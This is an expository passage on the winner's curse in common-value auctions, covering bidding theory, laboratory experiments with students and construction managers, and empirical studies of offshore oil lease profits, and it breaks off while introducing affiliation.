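Hendricks and Porter treat random bidding as an approximation, accepting that oil companies do not choose bids by "spinning roulette wheels". If each outsider has a rough estimate that the insider cannot see, it can follow a fixed rule and still be unpredictable to the insider. Whether outsiders have such private estimates also explains why accounts of the theory can seem to disagree about their profits. Outsiders make zero profit on average if the insider knows everything they know. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences'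 *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) notes that the less informed bidder in Wilson's 1967 example can still bid profitably. Kagel and Levin find the same in a model where outsiders have private signals. In their model, the insider also bids more when more outsiders take part.

### When the price approaches the true value

In the uniform example, the winner's profit shrinks as bidders join, and the price gets closer to the tract's value. For a tract worth 100, the average winning bid is 95.2 with four bidders, 97 with seven and 99.8 with a hundred. Each bidder still knows the value only to within 12. The winner's estimate gets worse with more bidders, and is almost 12 too high with a hundred. The price is accurate because every bidder knows how far off the highest signal is likely to be and subtracts that amount.

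Wilson proved in 1977 that the price converges to the true value as the number of bidders grows, for models in which the whole range of possible signals shifts up with the value. The uniform example has this property. A bidder can receive a signal of 111.5 if the tract is worth 100, but not if it is worth 99. Wilson later called his argument "awkward" because it relied on this property.

Milgrom (1979), in *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, replaced the shifting range with a necessary and sufficient condition on bidders' information. Roughly, some possible signals must be so much more likely at the true value than at any lower one that they nearly rule out the lower ones, though no bidder has to know the value. Lee and Kim (2022), in *Revisiting the convergence theorem for competitive bidding in common value auctions*, note that Milgrom's theorem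 establishes convergence in probability, which is weaker than the almost sure convergence in Wilson's result. Convergence in probability means that the chance of the price being wrong by more than any fixed amount falls towards zero.

Normal errors meet Milgrom's condition, because an extremely high signal is far more likely if the tract is valuable. The condition can fail in two ordinary ways. Suppose every company gets a report that says only "good" or "poor", and one report in five is wrong. With a hundred companies, somebody almost certainly gets a good report whether or not there is oil, so the best report reveals very little. Errors with very heavy tails, such as Cauchy errors, cause a similar problem, because an enormous estimate is then almost as likely for a poor tract as for a rich one.

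These theorems apply to auctions with many bidders, but lease sales seldom have many. Hendricks and Porter count an average of 3.5 bidders on wildcat tracts off Louisiana and Texas from 1954 to 1969. With three or four bidders in the uniform example, the price is still $5 million or $6 million below the value of a $100 million tract.

### What bidders need to know

To bid this way, a company has to know how many rivals it faces, how accurate everyone's estimates are and which values were plausible beforehand. It must also expect its rivals to reason as it does. Wilson, who advised companies and the US Department of the Interior on lease sales, warned that because the analysis assumes such common knowledge, it is only a guide to bidders' incentives. The executives he met had trouble seeing what winning implied about their estimates, and were often more interested in "bidding to win" than in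 improving their valuations.

A company that discounts its bid to correct for winning can still lose money if it overrates the accuracy of its estimate. Suppose that all the bidders in the example follow the equilibrium rule but believe their estimates are accurate to within 8 when the true figure is 12. They therefore subtract 8 from their signals. With four bidders, the winner pays an average of 99.2 for a tract worth 100 and makes almost no profit. With seven, the winner pays an average of 101 and loses money.

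Losses in company records could therefore come from bidders who ignored what winning implies or from bidders who allowed for it but trusted their geologists too much. The model shows that bidders who reason correctly and know how accurate their estimates are will not lose on average, but it doesn't show whether real bidders meet either condition. To remove the uncertainty about accuracy, Kagel and Levin (1986) ran auctions with human bidders in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*. The experimenters set the item's value and the spread of the signals, and told the bidders the spread.

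## Laboratory auctions: who falls for the winner's curse

When an oil company buys a lease, nobody knows what the tract is worth, so the company's records cannot show how wrong its estimate was on the day of the sale. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter sets the value and knows what information each bidder had, and so can tell whether the winners paid too much and whether they could have avoided it with the information they had.

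### Jars of coins

*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the first experiment of this kind, with 419 MBA students at Boston University. Each of 12 classes took part in four sealed-bid auctions. The items were 800 pennies, 160 nickels, and two lots of paper clips, one valued by the experimenters at two cents per clip and the other at four. Each item was worth $8, but the students did not know this. The highest bidder paid the bid and received the item's value in cash. Students also estimated each item's value, and the most accurate estimate in each auction won $2.

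The students' estimates were too low, averaging $5.13 for items worth $8. This should have protected the winners, since anyone who paid the average estimate would have made almost $3. But the winning bid averaged $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. If the items had been worth only $5.13, the average loss would have been $4.88.

The average winning bid varied widely across the 48 auctions. It was below $8 in 22 of them and above $9 in 23. Bazerman and Samuelson had told students how many people they were bidding against, from 3 to 25, but did not put them into actual groups. Instead, they took the highest bid in every group that could have been drawn from the class and averaged those bids. One absurd bid can therefore count many times, since each student in a class of 40 belongs to 65 percent of the possible groups of 26. Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledged that "a handful of grossly inflated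 bids" strongly influenced the averages, and some of those bids may have come from carelessness rather than high estimates.

The students' bids depended almost entirely on their estimates. Each extra dollar in an estimate went with an extra 53 cents in the bid. Students who were less sure of their estimates bid only slightly lower, and the number of rivals made no significant difference to individual bids. The winning bid therefore rose by about 18 cents for each additional bidder.

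None of these students saw any results until all four auctions were over. They might have stopped overpaying after losing money once or twice.

### Auctions with feedback

Kagel and Levin ran auctions based on the uniform example from auction theory, in which every signal lies within *e* of the true value. They told each bidder the lowest and highest values that the bidder's own signal allowed. Bidders usually started with about $10 in cash, and after every auction they saw all the bids, all the signals and the true value. Anyone whose balance fell below zero had to stop bidding.

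Losses were easy to avoid, because a bidder who followed the equilibrium rule of bidding *e* below the signal could never lose.

Kagel and Levin report that beginners lost money even after two or three practice rounds. In the first nine auctions of each of 11 sessions, winners lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Only 17 percent of the auctions produced a profit. Overbidding was too widespread to be explained by a few reckless bidders, since 59 percent of all bids were above the level at which the holder of the highest signal would break even. About 41 percent of the subjects eventually went bankrupt.

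The 1986 experiment used people who had already taken part in at least one session. According to Thaler, groups of three or four earned 65.1 percent of the equilibrium profit, while groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction instead of earning the predicted $4.68. Those figures weight every series of auctions equally, regardless of length. If every auction is weighted equally instead, the small groups earned 58 percent of the equilibrium profit, and the large groups lost $0.54 per auction against a predicted gain of $4.82.

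The large groups clearly earned far less than they could have. It is less certain that they lost money, since none of the five large-group series had an average result that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that winners lose money on average is therefore stronger for beginners than for people with some practice.

In small groups 19 percent of winning bids were above the break-even level, compared with 54 percent in large groups. Many of the same people bid in both, so the difference was not due to who took part. The equilibrium bid hardly changes as the group grows, but these subjects bid more. Kagel and Levin concluded that experienced bidders responded to the competition but not to what winning implied about the item's value. The bidders had apparently learned from their losses how much to shade their bids in a small group, but not why, so the habit helped them little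 when the group size changed.

### Were the bidders just gambling with the experimenters' money?

The economists Robert Hansen and John Lott offered a different explanation in 1991. Subjects could not lose more than their balances, so someone with only a dollar left might sensibly bid high, risking that dollar for a chance at a large profit.

Kagel and Levin replied that balances were rarely that low. With *e* at $30, they calculated that a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. Hansen and Lott's argument also implies that overbidding should be worst in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but it was worst in large ones.

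Other experimenters changed the rules to test the objection. Barry Lind and Charles Plott gave subjects a steady income from a second set of auctions in which they were sure to make money. Subjects who still finished in debt had to work it off by photocopying or running errands, but the winner's curse persisted. James Cox and colleagues gave bidders a new balance before each auction, large enough that they could not go bankrupt, and did not find that this made them more cautious. In one comparison, experienced subjects even bid more with these balances. However, they were paid for only a few of those auctions, so they may have taken them less seriously.

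### How much experience helps

Practice reduces the losses. *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information* (Kagel and Levin, 1999) describes "super-experienced" bidders as having largely overcome the winner's curse. The table compares sealed-bid results at three levels of experience. The maximum error in bidders' signals, *e*, was $12 for beginners and $18 for super-experienced bidders, and it varied in the middle group. Each result is therefore best judged against its own equilibrium figure.

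| Experience | Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4 | −$1.32 | $5.01 |
| Beginners | 7 | −$3.75 | $2.76 |
| At least one earlier session | 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| At least one earlier session | 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Super-experienced | 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Super-experienced | 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Even the most experienced bidders earned only about half of the equilibrium profit in groups of four and a fifth in groups of seven. They had learned to avoid losses, but in the larger groups they still gave most of the profit to the seller.

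Kagel and Levin (1989) point out in *First-Price Common Value Auctions* that average profits turned positive partly because the worst overbidders had gone bankrupt, not only because bidders learned. An industry's results could improve in the same way without any firm changing how it bids.

### Construction managers

A common criticism of these experiments is that professionals would not make students' mistakes. Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested this by inviting managers from construction firms to bid in auctions that imitated bidding for building contracts, where the lowest bid wins. The winner's curse in these auctions comes from underestimating the cost rather than overestimating the value, because the winner tends to be the bidder whose cost estimate was furthest below the true cost.

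Thaler writes that the experimenters worried the managers would "take them to the cleaners". But the managers did no better or worse than the students, who lost money in both small and large groups. This is puzzling, since a construction firm that bid this way on real contracts would soon fail. Dyer and colleagues think that managers avoid the curse at work by using rules of thumb tied to particular situations. For example, a manager may know how much to add to the estimate for a familiar kind of building, but not to a number from an experimenter.

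A later experiment by Glenn Harrison and John List supports this explanation. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) reports that experienced traders in the experiment mostly avoided the winner's curse when bidding in their usual role but often fell for it in an unfamiliar one.

These results make it hard to estimate from laboratory data how often companies overpay. A subject has a few dollars at stake and bids alone, while an oil company has millions at stake and can employ specialists such as Atlantic Richfield's to study the problem for years. The subject's task is easier in other ways, because the experimenter states exactly how accurate the signals are and reveals the value after each auction. A company may wait a decade to find out what a lease was worth. A subject who loses about $10 also goes bankrupt and has to leave, while a large company can overpay for years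 and survive.

### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

Bidders in an auction have to think about rivals as well as value. In 1985 Samuelson and Bazerman published a problem with no rivals. The subject represents a company that wants to buy another, whose value depends on the result of an oil exploration project. The target is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share under its present owners, and would be worth 50 percent more to the buyer. The buyer must make a single offer before the result is known. The owners reply after learning the result, and they will accept any offer that at least matches the target's value to them.

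A buyer whose $60 offer is accepted loses $15 on average. The owners accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so when they accept, it is worth an average of $30 to them and $45 to the buyer. Most people overlook this and reason that, because the company is worth an average of $50 to its owners and $75 to the buyer, an offer of about $60 should benefit both sides.

The same is true of any offer *B* up to $100. If the owners accept, the company is worth *B*/2 to them on average and therefore 3*B*/4 to the buyer, who has paid *B*. Since the chance of acceptance is *B*/100, the expected result of making the offer is

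$$\frac{B}{100}\left(\frac{3B}{4}-B\right) = -\frac{B^2}{400}.$$

An offer of $60 loses $9 on average, counting the times the owners refuse. The best offer is zero, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to its owners.

Thaler reports that more than 90 percent of subjects made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Subjects playing for real money offered a little less than those who were not, but the results were otherwise similar.

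Repetition did not help much either. Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll had 69 MBA students at Northwestern University play 20 rounds for money. After each round, the students saw the company's true value and what they had gained or lost. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, starting on average in the eighth round. The others showed no sign of learning, and their average offer rose slightly towards the end.

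The feedback is hard to interpret. A buyer who keeps offering $60 makes a profit in 20 percent of rounds, loses money in 40 percent and buys nothing in the rest. The average loss is $30 and the average gain is $15, but the buyer can easily blame a loss on bad luck in the oil exploration. When the owners refuse an offer, the buyer learns that the company was worth more than $60, so a higher offer seems like the solution.

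### Explaining the mistake

In *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005), Eyster and Rabin proposed that people correctly predict what others will do but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. In the takeover problem, such a buyer knows that higher offers are more likely to succeed but does not fully recognize that the owners refuse when the company is valuable.

A number χ between 0 and 1 measures how much a person neglects the connection between others' actions and their information. At 0 the person reasons correctly, and at 1 the person sees no connection. In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car priced at $1,000 is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good car is worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only an owner of a worthless car would sell for $1,000, so a buyer who reasons correctly refuses. A buyer with a χ of 1 thinks that a car on offer still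 has an even chance of being good and values it at $1,500. In general, a buyer values the car at 1,500χ dollars, and so buys the worthless car if χ is above two-thirds.

Partial cursedness can explain why Kagel and Levin's subjects did well in small groups and badly in large ones. In the uniform example with *e* at 12, bidders with a χ of one-half use a discount halfway between the equilibrium discount and the fully cursed one. They subtract 9 from their signals when there are four bidders and 7.7 when there are seven. On average, the winner gains 1.8 with four bidders and loses 1.3 with seven. The model also correctly predicts that bids rise as the group grows.

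Eyster and Rabin compared their model with data from several kinds of experiments, including auctions, trading and voting. With one exception, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than the standard equilibrium, where χ is 0. This is stronger evidence than a better fit to a single experiment, which an extra adjustable parameter would be expected to produce. Eyster and Rabin also note that the model gives unrealistic predictions in some settings, and that its predictions can change when the same game is described differently.

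Crawford and Iriberri's rival explanation, level-*k* thinking, is that people misjudge how others choose. A level-0 player follows some naive rule, such as bidding at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. A bidder who thinks the others are bidding at random doesn't see that winning suggests their own estimate was too high, and so pays too much.

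In *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, Brocas, Carrillo and Castro ran auctions with two bidders who had a mixture of private and shared information. Subjects overbid by more than the usual winner's curse explains, and both theories accounted for only some of the results.

### Removing the seller

In both theories, the winner's curse comes from wrong beliefs about other people. Charness and Levin therefore turned the takeover problem into a game with no other players. Subjects saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, which a computer turned over and shuffled. They made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise they paid and received nothing. The best bid is zero, as in the original takeover problem.

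Subjects still overbid, even though there was no seller whose behaviour they could misjudge. They bid zero only 8 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks.

A simpler version had only two values, with 50 cards worth 0 and 50 worth 99. The only sensible bids are 0, which risks nothing, and 99, which buys any card. Bidding 99 loses about 25 on average, because it gains 49.5 half the time and loses 99 the other half. Charness and Levin calculate that a fully cursed player would bid 0 in this game even if the computer counted as a seller, and so would a level-*k* player who assumed that the computer accepted bids at random. More than 80 percent of the bids were 0 or 99, but many were 99, the worse of the two.

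Some subjects might have avoided bidding zero because it was boring, or because they enjoyed gambling. To check for boredom, Charness and Levin raised all the card values by 20, so that the best bid was above zero and made a profit on average. To check for a taste for gambling, they offered 86 other people the two-value game as a choice between four lotteries, each with the same gains, losses and odds as one possible bid.

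| Task | Best bid | How often subjects chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cards, values 0 to 99 | 0 | 8–40% |
| 100 cards, values 20 to 119 | 40 | 2–3% (83–88% bid more) |
| Two values, 0 and 99 | 0 | 30–59% |
| Two values, 20 and 119 | 20 | 49–58% |
| Lotteries matching 0 and 99 | 0 | 85% |
| Lotteries matching 20 and 119 | 20 | 75% |

Most people rejected the bad gamble when they could see its odds, so a love of risk explains only a small part of the overbidding. Subjects seem to have trouble working out those odds from the rules. They need to consider what a successful bid would imply about the card, and many bid without doing so.

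Eyster and Rabin have a partial defence. They say their theory can also be read less literally, as a claim that people do not look for the connection between an event and the information behind it. That reading would apply to cards as well as to sellers, though predicting the bids would need a different model. The card game also does not show that beliefs about rivals are unimportant in auctions, where bidders could make both mistakes at once.

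Subjects overbid less when Charness and Levin gave them longer instructions and asked them to work through more examples of bids and card values. The share of zero bids in the 100-card game rose by 18 to 19 percentage points, but most bids were still above zero.

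## Drilling results from offshore leases: did the winners lose money?

By the 1980s, production records showed what most of the oil companies' early Gulf leases had been worth, so economists could test the 1971 claim that the winners had earned less than a credit union would have paid them. Two groups studied nearly the same leases and reached opposite conclusions.

### The same leases at two discount rates

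Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen calculated in 1983 that the winners of 1,223 Gulf leases sold from 1954 to 1969 lost an average of $192,128 per lease. In *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (1987), Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found an average profit of $1.63 million, in 1972 dollars, on 1,200 leases off Louisiana and Texas sold in the same years.

A company pays its bonus on the day of the sale but earns income from oil and gas production over many years, so the lease's estimated value on that day depends heavily on the discount rate. Mead and colleagues used 12.5 percent a year, while Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used 5 percent after inflation.

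Suppose a lease costs 6 million dollars up front, including drilling, and brings in 1 million a year from the fourth year to the fifteenth. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that income is worth 7.7 million on the day of the sale, and the lease makes a profit of 1.7 million. At 12.5 percent, the same income is worth 4.3 million, and the lease loses 1.7 million. An average loss at 12.5 percent means that the leases as a group returned less than 12.5 percent a year, but the winners may still have got back far more than they spent.

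Rising prices do not explain the profits the later study found. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau valued all production at the inflation-adjusted price on the day of the sale, because prices had hardly moved since 1950 and bidders had little reason to expect the rise that began in 1973. Using the actual prices would have made the leases look even more profitable. But the study left out taxes, overheads and the cost of exploring before the sale, so the true profits were smaller than it reported.

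The right discount rate depends on what the companies could have earned on other investments of similar risk. If the 12.5 percent rate was not adjusted for inflation, it matches 5 percent after inflation only when prices rise by about 7 percent a year, much faster than they rose in the years of these sales. At 5 percent, the credit union claim looks wrong for the industry as a whole. But the industry average is a poor test of the winner's curse, because the discount rate determines whether it shows a profit or a loss. Comparisons between companies are more reliable, since Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that changing the discount rate had little effect on them.

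### Replaying the bids

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau assigned the bids to 18 bidders, most of them single companies and the rest partnerships or groups of smaller firms. They then ran two exercises on each bidder's record.

In one exercise, researchers calculated the average profit a company would have made if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. This removes the selection that occurs when rivals outbid the company on tracts they value more. If the result is a loss, the company's bids were too high even before allowing for the winner's curse. Some selection remains, because a company bids only on tracts that look good to it.

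The other exercise multiplied all of a company's bids by the same number, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and left its rivals' bids unchanged. The best multiple is the one that would have earned the company the most. A best multiple of 0.5 means the company should have halved all its bids.

The table shows some of the results, with profits in millions of 1972 dollars.

| Bidder | Leases won | Average profit on leases won | Average profit had it won every tract it bid on | Best multiple |
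|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Continental, Cities Service, Atlantic Richfield and Getty | 132 | 2.18 | 3.62 | 0.45 |
| Tenneco | 38 | 4.90 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Forest | 57 | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Phillips | 33 | −2.76 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Texaco | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |
| All 18 bidders | 1,200 | 1.63 | 3.76 | – |

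Nearly every bidder did worse on the tracts it won than it would have done on all the tracts it bid for, as one would expect when estimates of a common value contain errors. The overall gap, 3.76 million for tracts bid for against 1.63 million for tracts won, is an imperfect measure of this effect because a tract with eight bids counts eight times in the first figure and once in the second.

Phillips and Texaco both lost money, but for different reasons. Phillips would have made a profit had it won every tract it bid on, so its losses came from the particular tracts that its rivals left to it. With only 33 leases, bad luck may also have played a large part. Texaco would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau concluded that it consistently overestimated what tracts were worth. Its choice of tracts was not the problem, since they were good enough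 to make a profit before the bonus. Adjusting its bids for the winner's curse on the assumption that its estimates were unbiased would not have been enough to prevent the losses. Yet Texaco also bid regularly with Standard Oil of Indiana, and that partnership, which the study counted as a separate bidder, won 43 leases at an average profit of 1.69 million.

Twelve of the 18 bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and the median bidder would have done best by bidding 80 percent of what it did. Standard Oil of California would have made $358 million instead of $196 million by bidding 30 percent of what it did. It would have won fewer leases, but the second-highest bid on a tract was on average only about half the highest, so it could still have won some of its leases at a much lower price. Even the partnership that included Atlantic Richfield should have cut its bids by more than half,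 though Atlantic Richfield used its simulation to set offshore bids only in the last years of the period.

Each of these multiples was chosen in hindsight as the best of about 40 tried on the same noisy past results, so the profit at that multiple overstates what the company could have expected from bidding that way in future. Some multiples depended on the results of one or two tracts. The exercise also assumes that rivals would not have reacted.

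The low best multiples count against the suspicion that companies colluded in these sales. If they had secretly agreed to keep bids down, any one of them could have gained by breaking the agreement and bidding more, so most best multiples would have been above one, but only five were. Risk aversion could also explain high bids, since cautious bidders pay more to avoid losing an object whose value they know. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau doubted that this applied to oil, where at least 60 percent of the wildcat tracts that attracted bids were worth nothing or less before the bonus. A cautious company might well bid less for such risky tracts.

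### Losses on crowded tracts

On wildcat tracts, which are in undrilled areas, the winner's average profit tended to fall as the number of bids rose. It was negative on tracts with seven or more bids, even though these were the most valuable. Laboratory subjects showed a similar pattern.

Perhaps the companies, like the subjects, did not lower their bids enough when they faced many rivals. But the subjects knew how many rivals they had, and the companies may not have. If the companies didn't know, even a careful bidder would do badly on tracts with many bidders.

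Companies can lose money on tracts that attract many bidders even if they allow for the winner's curse. Suppose that every tract is worth 10 million dollars and that companies' estimates are unbiased, with normal errors of standard deviation 3 million. Half of the tracts attract two bidders and half attract ten. Nobody can tell which is which before the sale, so each company bids 4 million less than its estimate. With two bidders, the winner makes an average profit of 2.3 million. With ten, the highest estimate is on average 4.6 million too high, so the winner loses about 0.6 million on average. Winners still make about 0.85 million per tract over all the tracts, so losses on the crowded tracts alone don't show that the companies ignored the winner's curse.

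Counting the bids after the sale makes the problem worse, because companies that study a tract and dislike it don't bid. A tract can therefore draw many bids partly because many companies overestimated it, so sorting leases by the number of bids also sorts them, to some extent, by the size of the companies' errors.

Two other explanations fit less well. Collusion, with companies taking turns to win at low prices, could explain higher profits on tracts with few bids, but those tracts were less valuable, so there was less to gain by colluding. Inexperience doesn't fit either, because the tracts with many bids did worse relative to the others in the later sales. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau suggest that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen good returns and then become too aggressive in the late 1960s.

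### Bidding against the company next door

Drainage tracts lie next to a tract where someone has already found a deposit. A company that owns the neighbouring lease has its own drilling results, while everyone else relies on seismic surveys and whatever production they can observe. Hendricks and Porter compared the two kinds of lease, with dollar figures in millions of 1972 dollars. Tract value is revenue minus drilling costs, and net profit is tract value minus the royalty and the bonus the winner pays.

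| | Wildcat | Drainage |
|---|---|---|
| Leases sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Leases drilled | 748 | 124 |
| Productive leases | 385 | 86 |
| Average number of bidders | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Average winning bid | 2.67 | 5.76 |
| Average tract value | 5.27 | 13.51 |
| Average net profit | 1.22 | 4.63 |

Drainage tracts, which lie next to earlier federal leases, were safer than other tracts and earned almost four times as much profit, yet fewer companies bid on them. If all bidders had been equally well informed, the higher profits should have attracted more competition. Hendricks and Porter explained the difference by dividing the winners of 114 drainage tracts into neighbours and outsiders.

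Neighbours kept about 44 percent of the value of the tracts they won, compared with an average of 23 percent for winners of wildcat tracts. Outsiders almost exactly broke even on average. They made money on the tracts they won against a neighbour's bid and lost money on the 19 tracts where no neighbour bid. A company that had drilled next door and did not bid usually had a good reason, but because the bids were sealed, an outsider learned only after winning that no neighbour had bid.

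The theory of unequally informed bidders predicts this whole pattern, including the losses. Outsiders would have lost money overall if they had ignored their disadvantage, but they broke even, so they must have bid cautiously enough for their gains on some tracts to offset their losses on others. The bids also fit the division into informed and uninformed companies. Neighbours bid higher on tracts that turned out to be more profitable, but outsiders' bids were hardly related to profitability.

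Neighbours may have done so well because of limited competition as well as better information. On 74 of the 114 tracts, more than one company owned a neighbouring lease, but fewer than 20 of these tracts drew bids from more than one neighbour. Competition between well-informed neighbours should have removed much of their profit, yet they earned about as much on the 74 tracts as on those with only one neighbour. Hendricks and Porter concluded that the neighbours had probably coordinated their bids, which the law allowed them to do through joint ventures. The outsiders' results are therefore better evidence about the winner's curse.

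### Measuring the curse from bids and production

The losses on crowded tracts could still mean either that companies misjudged the winner's curse or that they did not know how many rivals they had. Separating these explanations requires knowing how many companies might have bid, not how many did. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) estimated the number of potential bidders for wildcat tracts sold from 1954 to 1970 in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, using production records up to 1991.

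Before a sale, several oil companies, typically six, would share the cost of a seismic survey covering about 50 tracts. Each company then chose the promising tracts and studied them more closely on its own. Scouts could see which rivals were working in an area, but not which tracts those rivals had rejected. The study therefore counted a large company as a potential bidder on a tract if it had bid on that tract or one nearby. It focused on the 12 companies and partnerships that bid most often, which made about 80 percent of all bids.

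The table groups the tracts by number of potential bidders. Dollar figures are in millions of 1982 dollars, and tract value is net of drilling costs and royalties but not of the bonus.

| | One to six potential bidders | More than six |
|---|---|---|
| Tracts | 501 | 752 |
| Average highest bid | 2.76 | 8.51 |
| Average tract value | 8.00 | 12.12 |
| Average loss of value associated with winning | 2.73 | 6.13 |

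On average, both the more competitive and the less competitive tracts were worth more than the highest bid. Hendricks and colleagues found no significant difference in the winners' profits between the two groups. If companies had failed to allow for more rivals, their profits should have been much lower on the more competitive tracts, and perhaps negative. This favours the explanation that companies could not tell in advance which tracts would attract many bidders.

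The last row of the table is the study's estimate of the curse. For each level of bid, the economists compared the average value of all the tracts on which large companies had bid that amount with the average value of those they had won with that bid. For instance, tracts that large companies won with a bid of $1 million were worth about $2 million less on average than all the tracts on which they had bid that amount when there were few potential rivals, and about $5 million less when there were many. The economists gave each bid less weight when there were more bids on the same tract, to avoid counting crowded tracts repeatedly. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of $1.18 million and $1.61 million, but the effect was large, at slightly more than the average winning bid on the less competitive tracts and three-quarters of it on the others.

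This measures how much winning should lower a company's estimate of a tract's value, whether or not its bid allows for that. Most of the large companies' bids did. On the more competitive tracts, they bid about a third of the average value of the tracts they would win at that price. Texaco was again an exception, because at every bid level the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than its bids.

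A further test asked whether the allowance was the right size. At the best bid, as in the uniform example, the gain from winning a few more close contests equals the cost of paying more for tracts the company would have won anyway. For a bid *b*, let *G*(*b*) be the probability of winning, *g*(*b*) the density of the best rival bid at that amount, and *v*(*b*) the average value of a tract on which the best rival has bid the same. Then

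$$G(b) = g(b)\,[v(b)-b], \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(b) = b + \frac{G(b)}{g(b)}.$$

The right-hand side can be calculated from the bids alone, while the production records give the actual value of tracts where two companies bid about the same. On the more competitive tracts, the two figures agreed for most bids, though not for those below $500,000 or above $10 million. On the less competitive ones, tracts that attracted bids of more than about $1 million were worth less than the bids implied, apparently because the companies had overestimated them and bid too much. A model in which companies ignore what winning reveals about a tract's value failed the test in both groups.

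The test can go wrong if companies knew things about the tracts that the economists could not observe. Higher prices after 1973 may also have encouraged companies to produce more than bidders had foreseen, making the leases look like better bargains than they had seemed at the time. If each company's value was mostly private, perhaps because drilling costs differed, the same bids would imply profits of around $20 million per lease. Hendricks and colleagues found this implausible, because preparing to bid on a tract cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars and profits that large should have drawn in many more bidders. Assuming common values, they found profits small enough that the combined costs of all the companies that had studied each tract might account for them.

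### Why companies did better than laboratory subjects

Unlike inexperienced bidders in laboratory auctions, most large oil companies made money, and they seem to have allowed for the winner's curse. *The Role of Information in U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1995), a survey of the federal sales, goes further and argues that equilibrium models predict the outcomes accurately. But Texaco and the companies that overbid on the less competitive tracts did worse than that claim implies.

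If companies learned to avoid losses, they did not do so simply by bidding repeatedly. The most active companies had bid on hundreds of tracts, but a company could wait years for the results of a lease, and tracts with many bidders did worse in the later sales than in the earlier ones.

Companies that lost money might also have dropped out, as bankrupt subjects did in the laboratory. The 2003 study is open to this objection because its sample was the companies that bid most often. However, Texaco lost $374 million on the leases in its own account and remained a major oil company. In the 1987 study, the many small firms that bid only occasionally also made an average profit of $1.1 million per lease, although they too would have done better by bidding less. The exit of bad bidders therefore probably explains less in the Gulf than in the laboratory.

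Rules of thumb are a more convincing explanation. An oil company could learn to bid a third of its estimate without working out what winning implies, much as the construction managers had rules for familiar buildings. Atlantic Richfield's program recommended roughly that fraction. Hendricks and Porter point out that equilibrium strategies can be simple to follow even when they are hard to calculate. Bid records are not enough to tell whether a company understood the problem or had found a rule that worked. The difference would matter if conditions changed, because a company with only a rule would not know how to adjust it.

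Unlike the subjects, any company could also share information and bid jointly with others before late 1975, which reduces both the error in estimates and the number of rivals. Yet the 12 largest bidders made only 18.6 percent of their bids jointly with one another. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, explain this partly by arguing that a company with a very favourable estimate can win cheaply alone if everyone else bids timidly for fear of the curse, whereas in a partnership it would have to share the tract. They found that joint bids were rare on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders, as their theory predicted.

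All this evidence comes from the first 16 years of federal sales. The auction rules have changed little since 1954, but Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010) report in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* that bidding conditions have changed substantially. Profits on later leases are also harder to judge. Until 1973, an economist could reasonably assume that bidders expected prices to stay the same. After that, a lease could make a large profit or loss because the oil price moved, even if the company had estimated the amount of oil correctly.

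## Public information and auction rules that reduce overpayment

Oil companies protected themselves from the winner's curse by bidding far below their estimates. Sellers can reduce the need for this caution by publishing what they know about the item or by letting bidders watch each other bid. In theory, this also raises the price, because bidders who know more have less reason to bid low.

### Four ways to run an auction

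In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own sealed bid, and in a second-price auction, it pays the next-highest one. Two other common formats don't use sealed bids. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Dutch and first-price auctions are strategically the same because bidders in both must choose a price without learning anything from their rivals.

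Milgrom and Weber (1982) started from the older result that all four standard auction formats bring the same average price if each bidder knows what the item is worth to it and these values are independent. Bidders in a first-price auction bid below their values, and on average this reduces the seller's revenue by exactly as much as charging the winner only the second-highest bid does in a second-price auction. The formats bring different average prices only when one bidder's information is statistically related to another's.

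### Affiliation

The condition that separates the formats is affiliation, a strong form of positive correlation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates it with two bidders who can each have a high or a low estimate. Their estimates are affiliated if

$$P(\text{high, low})\times P(\text{low, high}) \le P(\text{low, low})\times P(\text{high, high}).$$

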